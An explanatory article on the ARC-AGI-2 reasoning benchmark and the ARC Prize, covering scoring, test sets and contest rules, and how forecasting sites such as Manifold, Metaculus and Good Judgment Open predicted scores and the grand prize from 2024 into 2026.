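# Metaculus and Manifold forecasts of ARC-AGI-2 scores and the ARC Prize grand prize

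## The benchmark, the prize and the forecasting platforms

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles that tests how well AI systems reason about unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2024 by AI researcher François Chollet and software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released it in March 2025. It replaced a set that Chollet published in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can pick up new skills as broadly as a person can.) The foundation looks for puzzles that ordinary people can solve and current AI systems mostly cannot, and it runs a yearly contest with a large cash prize for programs that solve them.

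Users of the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold have estimated the odds of when AI systems would reach given scores on ARC-AGI-2 and when somebody would win the grand prize. Those odds are hard to interpret without some detail about the test, because two systems can both score 60% on different puzzles under very different spending limits, and perhaps only one of them is eligible for prize money.

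### Tasks and scoring

Each puzzle, or task, starts with usually two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver must work out the rule from these pairs and use it to build the output for a new input grid. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours.

The task below is invented and much smaller than a real one. Slashes separate the rows of each grid; 0 is a blank cell, 1 is blue and 2 is red.

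| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 000 / 020 / 000 | 000 / 222 / 000 |
| Demonstration | 100 / 000 / 000 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Demonstration | 000 / 000 / 002 | 000 / 000 / 222 |
| Test | 001 / 000 / 000 | ? |

The coloured cell spreads in a direction set by its colour. Red fills the row and blue fills the column, so the answer is a blue right-hand column, 001 / 001 / 001. A solver who noticed only that cells fill their rows would answer 111 / 000 / 000. That answer gets five of the nine cells right but scores zero, because the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* require the shape, colours and positions to all match.

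People and machines get two attempts at each test grid because some tasks can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. Most tasks have one test grid. When a task has more, it counts as solved only if the solver gets every grid right, according to the official repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*.

Real tasks combine more rules than the invented one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, small rectangles with holes in them act as a key, and the solver uses the number of holes to work out which colour to give each of the other shapes. The designers also removed every older task that an entrant had solved in the original 2020 contest, where the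 winning programs mostly used brute force to try huge numbers of possible rules. At launch the public reasoning models scored in single digits, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise.

### Three test sets

Besides 1,000 training tasks, which anyone may use to build a system, ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 tasks each.

The public set and its answers are online. Anyone can run a model on the set and announce a result, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model was trained on the answers.

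The foundation keeps the semi-private set unpublished and uses it to test commercial models. Testing requires sending the tasks to the companies' servers, under agreements that forbid the companies to retain the data. The set is called "semi-private" because the foundation accepts that some of it may leak over time. The foundation also uses this set to calculate the running scores during the yearly contest.

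The private set decides the final contest standings, and the foundation has never exposed it to outside companies. GPT, Claude and other models that run only on their makers' servers therefore cannot be tested on it.

The foundation sorted tasks into the sets so that average human accuracy differs between them by no more than one percentage point. A system that has not overfitted, meaning tuned itself to the particular puzzles in one set, should score about the same on all three. But with so few tasks, a system that solves 85% of such puzzles in the long run will often score at least three points above or below that on any one set by chance. This variation matters when a forecast depends on a score threshold.

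### Verified scores and contest scores

A verified score is one the foundation measured itself on the semi-private set. Cost limits are looser than in the contest, but under its current testing policy ARC Prize chooses which systems to test and spends at most $10,000 on a run. Commercial models must generally come from a provider that takes in more than $10 million a month, because ARC Prize reasons that a company with many customers has less to gain from tuning a model to one test. The models receive a task and return a grid without using code tools or web search.

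Independent developers can also apply with a scaffold, which is software that prompts a model, runs its code and checks or refines its answers. They must publish the full solution, and the foundation accepts their score only if the results on the public and semi-private sets are within three points of each other.

Contest scores come from Kaggle, the data-science site where the foundation holds its yearly competition. In 2025, each submission ran on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors without internet access and had twelve hours to attempt the 240 tasks in the semi-private and private sets. In its launch post, ARC Prize (2025) valued that computing time at about $50, double the previous year's allowance.

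| | Verified score | Contest score (2025 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get one | Systems the foundation selects | Teams entering on Kaggle |
| Test set | Semi-private | Semi-private during the contest, private at the end |
| Models on outside servers | Allowed | Barred |
| Spending limit | $10,000 per run | About $50 of compute per submission |
| Open source | Required of independent developers | Required to win a prize |
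| Counts towards the grand prize | No | Yes |

The spending limit works out to about $83 per task for a verified run and 21 cents per task for a contest entry, a ratio of roughly 400 to one. Verified scores can therefore be much higher than contest scores. A forecaster who treats a leaderboard record as evidence about the prize has to explain how the same ability could run on four modest processors without internet access.

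### The 2025 grand prize

ARC Prize's archived contest page lists a 2025 grand prize of $700,000 for scoring at least 85% on the private set within Kaggle's limits. Up to five teams could share it. If no team reached 85% by the 3 November 2025 deadline, the money would stay in reserve for later contests. Another $125,000 was guaranteed to be paid out in 2025 for the top scores and best papers, and the foundation held back $175,000 for prizes it had not yet announced. Any of that $175,000 still unannounced when a team reached 85% would have been added to the grand prize.

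The page requires "at least 85%" in one place and a team that "surpasses" 85% in another. The difference matters because solving 102 of the 120 tasks gives exactly 85%. The page also mentions an efficiency of about $2.50 per task, which is inconsistent with $50 for 240 tasks. In practice, the processors and the time allowed limit how much computation an entry can use.

Entrants had to release their code before they learned their official private score. The foundation wanted methods that other researchers could reuse, and called open-sourcing central to the spirit of the contest. Both the hardware and the disclosure requirement therefore gave a company with a strong secret model reason to stay out.

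*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry that year reached 24%, far below the mark. For 2026, the foundation changed the grand prize to an award for the best write-up of a solution, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page.

### What counts as human level

Forecasters often ask when AI will match people, and this benchmark has more than one figure for human performance. Between November 2024 and May 2025, the foundation had 407 members of the public try candidate tasks on computers. It paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The median time on a test grid was a little over two minutes.

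In a table in its launch post, ARC Prize reported that the average tester scored 60%. The table also lists a "human panel" at 100%, because at least two people solved each task within two attempts.

The average depends on how attempts are counted. Chollet and colleagues found that testers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% with attempts grouped by task. Testing continued for two months after the launch post, so the later sessions may explain some of the difference from 60%. Most forecasting arguments have still used the 60% figure.

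The panel's score of 100% was guaranteed because the foundation discarded any candidate task that fewer than two people could solve. The score also pools the successes of hundreds of people, who solved different tasks, while a model's verified score comes from a single run of one system. The 100% figure is good evidence that the tasks are fair, but it overstates how well a capable individual would do on the whole test.

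The 85% mark comes from the prize rules and doesn't match any of the averages in the human study. On a set of 120 tasks, the average tester's 60% is 72 tasks, the prize mark of 85% is 102, and the panel's 100% is 120. A model that solves 73 tasks has beaten the average tester but is still 29 tasks short of the prize mark and 47 short of the panel. A model could therefore reach "human level by the end of the year" by one of these marks and fall far short by another, so a forecasting question has to specify which mark applies.

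### Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money called mana (Ṁ). Any user can post a question, and others buy YES or NO shares in the answer. When the question resolves, each share pays Ṁ1 if it is correct and nothing otherwise, so a price of Ṁ0.45 for a YES share implies a 45% chance of YES.

According to its FAQ, Manifold first matches a bet with limit orders, which are other users' standing offers to trade at a stated price. An automated market maker fills the rest by selling shares against a pool of mana, and it raises the price of YES as people buy it. When the pool is small, a single large bet can swing the odds.

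Suppose a trader spends Ṁ90 on YES at 45% in a market on whether any system will pass 85% by the end of the year. Ignoring the small price rise the purchase causes, this buys 200 shares. The trader receives Ṁ200 if the answer is YES, a profit of Ṁ110, and loses the Ṁ90 if it is NO. For a trader who puts the chance of YES at *p*, the expected profit is 200*p* − 90, which is zero at 45% and Ṁ30 at 60%. The trader can also sell before the market resolves. If a new record raised the price to 70%, the shares would sell for around Ṁ140, a gain of Ṁ50 regardless of the final outcome.

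Anyone who thinks the price is too low has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. Manifold argues that this makes prices converge on the truth. That depends on enough informed people trading for a currency they cannot cash out, and a small market on a technical question may not attract them.

The person who posts a question on Manifold also settles it and may use their own judgement, so a trader in an ARC-AGI-2 market is betting partly on how that person will interpret a phrase like "solves the benchmark". Manifold tells its moderators to overrule a creator when everyone agrees that the outcome is wrong under the written criteria, but to leave a decision alone if the creator can defend it, even poorly. A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous decision gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. If the criteria are unclear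 and the creator does not settle the market, three moderators can settle it if they all agree. Otherwise, they cancel it and the traders get their mana back.

### Metaculus

Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading shares at a price. They can revise their forecasts as often as they like, and they earn scores for accuracy once the answer is known. The site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, which Metaculus describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In an example from its FAQ, three people at 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community prediction of 60%, which falls to 50% when the person at 60% withdraws. A very confident user cannot move the community prediction further by staking more, as a rich trader can move the price on Manifold.

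For a question such as "When will an AI system reach 85%?", each user spreads probability over a range of dates. The site then shows the crowd's median date and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The crowd gives a 50% chance that the event will happen between those two percentiles, and a 25% chance that it will happen after the 75th or not at all.

Only Metaculus administrators can settle a question. They treat the resolution criteria, the rules that decide the outcome, much like a contract, and the criteria take precedence over any conflicting background text. The administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Nobody receives a score in either case. Administrators can also clarify the wording while forecasting is open, though they try to avoid changes that would hurt forecasters who relied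 on a reasonable reading of the original. If a question's source, such as a leaderboard, shuts down or becomes obsolete, they look for a close equivalent unless the question includes other instructions.

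## December 2024 to December 2025: forecasts of the first contest

Before ARC-AGI-2 came out, forecasters were already arguing about which scores counted. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. o3 scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-1 using a very large amount of computation. Metaculus used that date to resolve a question about when the 85% mark would be reached, but the score did not count in a Manifold market with a spending limit.

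### Precedents on ARC-AGI-1

The Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85% on Francois* had a recorded median of 8 July 2026 when it resolved. The middle half of the forecast ran from 27 June 2025 to 5 March 2028, so forecasters had given only about a 25% chance to an earlier date. Their error fits the common view that forecasters underestimated progress on the benchmark, but it is weak evidence because only four people took part.

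Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set more conditions for Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*. He allowed systems to call commercial models over the internet, which the prize contest forbade, but limited their running cost to roughly $10,000. He would count a method from the day its makers first reported it and exclude any that looked heavily overfitted. He would also accept 85% in the contest itself, unless there was a clear reason to think the method would not transfer. He said he did not know how to apply the cost limit to a private model with no known price.

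OpenAI then announced such a model, o3. A cheaper run scored 83% on the public set, two points short of 85%. The expensive run passed 85%, but a trader pointed out to Greenblatt that it had cost far more than the limit and suggested that the option for 1 January 2025 should resolve NO, which it did. Another trader sold Ṁ477 of YES shares on seeing the 83% and regretted trading before reading the fine print.

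Traders still expected a qualifying system soon. In about June 2025 they gave a 91% chance that one would arrive by 1 January 2026, and by 29 October Manifold had the same option at 82%. (Archived copies of Manifold pages can be older than the date of archiving, so a price "by 29 October" is one that held on that day or earlier.)

Jacob Pfau's Manifold market, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, attracted 202 traders and stood at 49% by 16 December 2024, four days before the o3 announcement. Some of the early optimism rested on little evidence. When a trader called mckiev offered to stake Ṁ50,000 on YES at 75%, another asked why, given that the best score was then about 30%. The answer was mostly "vibes", along with the points that the tasks seemed easy and that companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. Later buyers had better evidence, citing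 a November 2024 paper on test-time training, in which a model trains further on a puzzle's demonstrations before answering it. Combined with a program-writing method, test-time training reached 61.9% on the public set.

Pfau had anticipated that the organisers might change the rules, so his criteria kept the bar at 85% on the private set whatever the new requirements were. ARC Prize (2024) had promised to hold the contest every year until somebody beat the benchmark, with details for 2025 to follow early in the new year. The criteria did not specify which puzzles the set would contain, so 85% could become harder to reach. When the possibility of a harder set came up in the comments, one trader thought a switch would be unfair to people who had put a lot of work into solutions, unless the fine print had warned them.

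By 12 March 2025, twelve days before ARC-AGI-2 came out, the title of Pfau's market included the words "v1, 2024 dataset". The list of related markets beside Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* showed its price at 29%. The new title settled which puzzles counted, but it tied the market to the prize for the 2024 dataset. The 2025 contest used only ARC-AGI-2, so no entrant could win the old prize through it, and by 24 May traders had cut the price to 7%.

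### The market on a 50% score

The 2025 contest, the first on ARC-AGI-2, opened on 26 March. A Manifold user called Bayesian created the market *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*, whose title could cover any score by any system. Under its description, however, the market would resolve according to the score of the submission that received the contest's Top Score Prize.

A trader called bens pointed out early that the winning entry would have to be open source and run on about $50 of compute, while a model such as "O4 or whatever" might do much better in ARC Prize's own tests. Bayesian at first saw no mismatch, because the Top Score Prize went to the best entry under those limits. So bens asked whether the market was about a score that met the contest's criteria or about any AI lab reaching 50% under any conditions. Bayesian confirmed that only the contest score counted, assuming Bayesian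 had understood the prize rules correctly.

The answer helped bens, who had bet NO while assuming the looser reading. Under that reading, any system that reached 50% would count, including a commercial model, even if no contest entry came close. The strict reading counted only a prize-winning entry, which made YES less likely and NO shares worth more.

The description gave the Top Score Prize as $75,000, which was wrong or at least out of date. ARC Prize's archived rules list $50,000 for the top five scores, of which $25,000 went to the winner. No trader seems to have relied on the figure, and it did not affect the outcome.

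Traders also tried the puzzles. Bayesian found them harder than the old ones and thought it odd that people's reported success rate was still about 60% if each task took 20 times as long. Another trader replied that, according to Chollet, most people could solve the tasks in under five minutes and two attempts, and said they had scored above 90% on some of the public ones. The same trader added that the set was mostly much harder for AI now that the easily solved older tasks were gone. That was a good reason to bet NO, and some traders made large offers to do so. One was a standing order for Ṁ5,000 of NO at 50%, which would win Ṁ5,000 if it was filled and the market resolved NO.

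The price of the 50% market moved a good deal while few people were trading. It was at 30% and then 38% at some point before late May, according to copies of a related Manifold market, *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*. It was at 20% by 24 May, 21% by 7 June and 17% by 14 July, when 55 people had traded.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. One person who had bet on the 50% market explained the bet in an online discussion of AI results at the mathematics olympiad. The bettor said people seemed to judge how far a benchmark was from being solved by how impressive a human with the target score would be. The bettor argued instead that a score already above 10% showed that models were fundamentally capable of the task and that more of the same research would finish it. Traders could therefore make easy mana by being more optimistic than the market about such benchmarks, and the bettor considered ARC-AGI-2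 the obvious candidate.

The bettor then noticed that Grok 4 had not moved the price, read the rules and sold. The contest's offline rule excluded Grok 4 and any stronger model of its kind. The bettor looked instead for a market on ARC Prize's open leaderboard but did not find one.

The general argument proved more accurate than the bet. The developer Jeremy Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* put the best language models at 16% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Verified scores passed 50% by the end of that year. The mistake was to apply a prediction about commercial models to a contest that excluded them.

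OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August caused a similar mix-up. After Bayesian posted an excited comment, a trader called Usaar33 asked what commercial models had to do with the market. Another trader had assumed that Bayesian had seen something about GPT-5, but could find no major improvement on the Kaggle leaderboard. Someone, apparently Bayesian, replied that a linked market had risen above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, but that GPT-5 "underperformed and i got owned". If that was Bayesian, then the trader who had explained the strict rule in the spring was also trading on news about commercial models, though perhaps in a different market.

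Manifold's market on a 50% score was at 16% by 13 September, almost unchanged from July. By 29 October it was at 6%, with days left for teams to enter and no contest score near the threshold. The market still had its original title then, but was later renamed *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, which matched the description, unlike the original. It resolved NO on 5 December, after 78 people had traded about Ṁ62,000. The most successful trader made Ṁ6,458.

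### The result of the 2025 contest

The contest closed on 3 November with 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, according to ARC Prize. The winner was NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. It scored 24.03% on the private set at about 20 cents per task (ARC Prize, 2025). The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%. The fourth- and fifth-place entries scored below 7%.

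NVARC combined two kinds of model and relied heavily on artificial puzzles made for training. One part used test-time training and built on the ARChitects' winning approach from 2024. The other drew on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters (the numbers a model learns) that drafts an answer and then revises it up to 16 times. The Tiny Recursive Model scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 on its own, and the paper describing it won the contest's first prize for papers.

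By the time ARC Prize announced the winners, it had also verified a 54% score for a system from the company Poetiq, at about $30 per task, 150 times what NVARC spent per task. If bens's looser reading had applied, the 50% market would have resolved YES on the same day. A trader with an accurate view of AI progress in 2025 could have lost money in this market by not reading one sentence of the description.

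The live scores, from the semi-private set, were higher than the final ones. NVIDIA reported that NVARC led the live leaderboard with 27.64%, 3.6 points above its private score. Undated live standings from ARC Prize allow a rough comparison for three other prize winners.

| Team | Live score | Final private score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% |
| the ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
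| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |

Some of this drop is to be expected. Teams submitted about ten entries each on average, and a team that keeps its best-scoring entry on the live leaderboard will tend to keep one that was lucky there. That luck doesn't carry over to the private set, so forecasters who watched the leaderboard needed to subtract a few points to predict the final result.

Giotto.ai led the live standings with 27.08% but is not among the five prize winners. Teams had to publish their code to be eligible, so a high place on the live leaderboard did not guarantee a place in the results.

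### Forecasts of the winning score

Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) concerned the top score on the live public leaderboard on 31 August rather than the final result. It opened on 26 May and closed to forecasts on 1 August. The median of its 124 forecasters was 23.95%, with a middle range from 21.96% to 26.68%, and they gave an 8.7% probability to a score above 30%.

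Metaculus resolved the question on 1 September. Giotto.ai's 27.08% is the best available guide to the answer, but the standings are undated and may be from before or after the deadline. If Giotto.ai already had that score on 31 August, the result was slightly above the crowd's middle range and about three points above its median of 23.95%. Either way, the forecasters were roughly right. Their median is close to NVARC's final 24.03% only by coincidence, since the two numbers refer to different test sets and to dates two months apart.

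Traders in Bayesian's second market, which split the winning score into ten-point brackets, were much more optimistic. By mid-September Manifold showed an expected score of 41.5%. Traders gave the favourite, the 30% to 40% bracket, a 33% chance, and the correct one, 20% to 30%, a 23% chance. Eligibility caused some confusion here too. One trader mentioned a 26% score on the leaderboard, then looked again and was unsure whether such submissions could win the Kaggle prize.

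Prices in the two markets were also inconsistent. The brackets from 50% upwards added up to 25.5%, but the market on whether the same prize-winning entry would reach 50% stood at 16%. A trader could have bought a YES share there for Ṁ0.16 and one share in each of the five brackets below 50% for a total of about Ṁ0.74. Exactly one of those shares would pay Ṁ1 whatever the score, so the trader was certain to make almost Ṁ0.10. Traders normally close such a gap, but the bracket market had only 29 of them, and in a market that small a few purchases would have used up most of the profit.

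The crowd at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, did better. Its question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) ended with 54% on the correct bracket, from 20% to 30%, and 28% on the next one, from 30% to 45%. Scores of 45% or more got 4% in total. However, the question ran from 18 July to 4 November, so its final forecast could draw on the whole live leaderboard, while the Manifold brackets date from mid-September at the latest. By the end of October, Manifold's 6% for a score of 50% or more was close to Good Judgment Open's 4% for 45% or more. The question also had just 17 forecasters, compared with an average of 154 on the site's older questions, so the result doesn't prove that one kind of platform beats the other.

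Forecasters did worse on a companion question, Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025). The 23 forecasters gave OpenAI 29%, Google 17%, and Anthropic and xAI 9% each. The six named AI companies, including DeepSeek and Meta, had 73% in total, and the correct answer, "Another organization", had 28%. The contest barred those companies' best commercial models, but the question's wording did not make this obvious. Both questions directed forecasters to ARC Prize's general leaderboard, which lists commercial models alongside contest entries.

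The two questions also had different rules for disqualified teams. A team that refused to meet the licensing obligations would still have counted as the best performer, but its score would not have counted as the winner's accuracy. If such a team had led the contest, Good Judgment Open would have resolved the questions using different teams.

### A grand prize before 2026

Manifold traders never thought a team was likely to win the grand prize in the first year. The market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* was at 12% on 12 March 2025, before ARC-AGI-2 came out, 8% on 13 September and 9% on 24 November. No team reached a score of 85%, and the prize went unclaimed.

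This market's description mentions the launch of ARC-AGI-2, so its creator must have rewritten it after the market opened. The market required a score of at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. If the organisers changed the test or the threshold, however, it would resolve YES on the first payment, or binding promise of payment, of whatever they then called the ARC Grand Prize. Pfau, by contrast, had kept his criterion fixed regardless of the organisers' decisions. The description also gave the grand prize as $1 million, but the 2025 rules offered $700,000.

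Even 8% looks high compared with the other forecasts. Traders in the bracket market had put a combined 3.5% on a winning score of 80% or more, and a score of 85% or more could be no likelier than that. Good Judgment Open's final forecast for 85% or higher was 1%. The rule-change clause may explain a little of the difference, because it allowed a YES resolution without an 85% score.

The price probably stayed at 8% or 9% mainly because of a lack of trading. The September and November copies of the market both show 78 traders and about Ṁ47,000 traded, so there was almost no activity in between. At a price of 9%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.91 and earns a profit of Ṁ0.09 if the prize goes unclaimed. That profit was close to certain once entries had closed on 3 November with NVARC leading on 27.64%, but collecting it meant tying up mana until the market resolved, so traders may simply not have bothered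 to push the price lower.

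## November 2025 to March 2026: scores jump and forecasts move

The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%, while the top verified score on the foundation's own leaderboard rose from 54% in early December 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. Traders raised their odds on the grand prize only moderately, because the contest barred the models behind those leaderboard scores. A market on a 90% score had no such restriction, and traders there ended up arguing about what counts as an AI model.

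### The jump in scores

The rise began on 18 November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer. Both scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the best earlier scaffolds, including Berman's, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Deep Think scored 45%, but ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats preview results as unofficial because the testing may be incomplete. That is probably why ARC Prize still named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6%, as the best verified commercial model on 5 December.

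Poetiq's scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize created a leaderboard category, "Model Refinements", for such systems. Six days later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro matched the score without a scaffold at about half the cost. A trader posted that result in Manifold's market *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?*.

In February, Google's upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6%. Imbue (2026), an AI company with its own scaffold, put Deep Think's cost at $13.62 per task. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% and the standard GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% for less than $2 per task, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5.4 Models Lead ARC-AGI-2 Performance Rankings*. Some scores on the public set were even higher, including 97.9% from the startup Confluence Labs.

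| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 45% | Provisional estimate only | Semi-private, unofficial |
| By 5 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Semi-private |
| By 5 Dec 2025 | Poetiq's scaffold with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 | Semi-private |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | Semi-private |
| By 16 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgraded) | 84.6% | $13.62 | Semi-private |
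| Late Feb 2026 | Confluence Labs' scaffold with Gemini | 97.9% | $11.77 | Public |
| By 27 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | – | Public |
| 27 Feb 2026 | Imbue's scaffold with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.1% | $8.71 | Public |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | – | Semi-private |

Deep Think scored 84.6%, just short of the 85% threshold that many forecasting questions used. With 120 tasks, 85% is 102 tasks and 84.6% is about 101.5, so Deep Think missed the threshold by half a task, far less than the variation expected from luck.

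A model can get half a task right because some tasks have more than one test grid. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the share with two at 29%. Under the official all-or-nothing rule, solving 101 tasks gives 84.2% and solving 102 gives 85.0%. A score of 84.6% falls between these, so the verified leaderboard apparently gives partial credit.

A verified score had passed 85% by 9 June 2026. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated table that starts on that day, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2%. The table's first score above 90% is 92.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

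The public-set scores are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.1% on the public set without Imbue's scaffold, but a trader in Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* put its leaderboard score at about 77%. People find the public and leaderboard puzzles equally hard, so the gap of about 11 points suggests that the model had an advantage on the published puzzles. Luck and different test settings could explain some of the gap.

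Poetiq had also found that many models did significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, an analysis covered in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Poetiq thought ARC-AGI-2 might have less of this problem than ARC-AGI-1 because its designers had matched the two sets more closely. The gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro is evidence against that.

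Familiarity with ARC material may have raised even the semi-private scores. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize saw the model correctly match numbers to the colours green and magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The foundation concluded that the training data probably contained a lot of ARC material, but it could not tell how much this helped or whether the companies had intended it.

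### Two forecasts for the end of 2025

In spring 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum said in a footnote to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* that they would not be surprised if the top score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026. The writer chose 60%, the average tester's score, as a lenient threshold for the models.

The forecast was correct by a margin of seven tasks, since GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 54.2% equals 65 tasks and 60% equals 72. The writer acknowledged how close it was. But "wouldn't be surprised" is not a probability, and someone who thought a score below 60% was fairly unlikely could also have written it. The forecast also didn't indicate how fast scores would rise. They went from 3% to 54% in eight months and passed 60% within the next two.

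Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, included ARC-AGI-2 in a bundle of five AI milestones. The market would resolve NO if any of them happened between 19 September and 31 December 2025:

- an AI system scores at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2
- an AI system wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- an AI model scores at least 90% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics
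- GPT-5 scores above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge
- TIME names artificial intelligence its Person of 2025.

Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, counted 1,278 traders and $211,000 in volume. YES shares, which paid out if none of the five events happened, last sold for 99.9 cents. That price implied a 0.1% chance that any of the five would happen, and so at most a 0.1% chance for the ARC-AGI-2 milestone. Earlier prices would be weaker evidence about the benchmark, because a trader might have bought NO expecting a particular TIME cover rather than a breakthrough on the puzzles.

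Traders had good reason to rule out a score of 85% by the deadline. A system would have had to solve 37 more tasks than GPT-5.2 Pro in under three weeks to reach it. The rules did not specify a test set, but no published score on either set was close enough to 85% by the deadline for the choice to matter.

### Odds on the grand prize

Manifold's market on a grand prize before January 2027 rose over the same months. It was at 35% at some point in 2025, according to a list of related markets on Manifold, and at 46%, with 75 traders, by February 2026. A similar market on a prize before 2030 was at 81% both in the 2025 list and on Manifold by February. The prices suggest that traders had come to expect an earlier win but were no more confident of one by 2030. However, the 2030 market had only 51 traders, who may simply not have updated its price.

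A much smaller market appears to have moved further. The expected date in Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* moved from 18 November 2031 to 29 August 2028. The first date was based on bets by only two traders, totalling Ṁ100. Six of the eight answers, covering 2029 to 2040, were each at exactly 10%, so that date mostly reflected a default spread that nobody had corrected.

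When Manifold showed the 2028 date, six people had traded Ṁ2,700. They gave 40% to a prize in 2025 or 2026 and 38% to one in 2027 or 2028. The 40% is roughly in line with the larger market's 46% for a prize before January 2027. The shift of more than three years in the date is poor evidence that forecasters had changed their minds.

The contest's rules and results help explain why the market price was only 46% when Deep Think's score of 84.6% was so close to the 85% needed for the prize. Deep Think's run cost about 65 times the 21 cents per task available to a contest entry. (The Manifold descriptions give the limit as 42 cents, which is $50 divided by 120 tasks instead of 240. With that limit, the ratio is 32.) The rules also barred Deep Think regardless of cost, and the best eligible entry had solved only about 29 tasks.

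Still, traders had some reason to raise the price. In December, ARC Prize wrote that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, while closing the gap in efficiency still required new science and ideas. The cost of a 54% score had halved within a week. Strong commercial models could also help entrants indirectly, by writing code or artificial training puzzles for a small model like NVARC's. It was hard to judge whether such help could close a gap of 73 tasks by the end of 2026, so a price a little below even odds was reasonable.

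Some people still hoped that a commercial score would count in the contest markets. After the market on a 50% winning score resolved NO, a Manifold trader asked whether it might reopen for GPT-5.2.

Commercial progress affected the market about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, much more directly. Traders bet on whether a plain transformer would reach 60% by 2030, and the market's creator ruled that the cost of running the model did not matter. The creator allowed common training methods, including reinforcement learning and artificial data, but excluded models with a built-in tree search or hand-written logic. A reputable outside organisation had to verify the score unless the result was publicly reproducible.

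The Manifold market reached 98%, with 25 traders. Verified scores were well above 60% by February, so the remaining doubt was probably about the models' design. AI companies do not publish the full architecture of their best systems, so traders could not be sure that Deep Think counted as a plain transformer under these rules.

### The market on a 90% score

The longest argument took place in Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, which had a deadline of April 2026. The account that created it, CalibratedGhosts, seems to have been shared by AI agents and a person who signed as "snigus". Snigus later said they had not made the market themselves, so the agents probably had. At first the market had no resolution criteria beyond its title, which did not define "model" or name a test set.

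In mid-February the price jumped 18 points to 48%. A trading bot called Terminator2 attributed the jump to hype and bet Ṁ30 on NO. It bet more as the price rose to 60%, for a total of Ṁ175. It put the chance of YES at 5% or less. Its main argument was that the record stood at 54%, so a system would have to gain 36 points in 43 days.

The record was out of date because Deep Think's 84.6% was already public, as snigus pointed out in a reply to the bot. Another trader offered to bet Ṁ1,000 on NO at 90% and invited the bot to bet on YES.

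The bot then sold some of its NO shares and raised its estimate to about 40%. A score above 90% requires solving more than 108 tasks, over 43 more than GPT-5.2 Pro had solved but only about seven more than Deep Think had.

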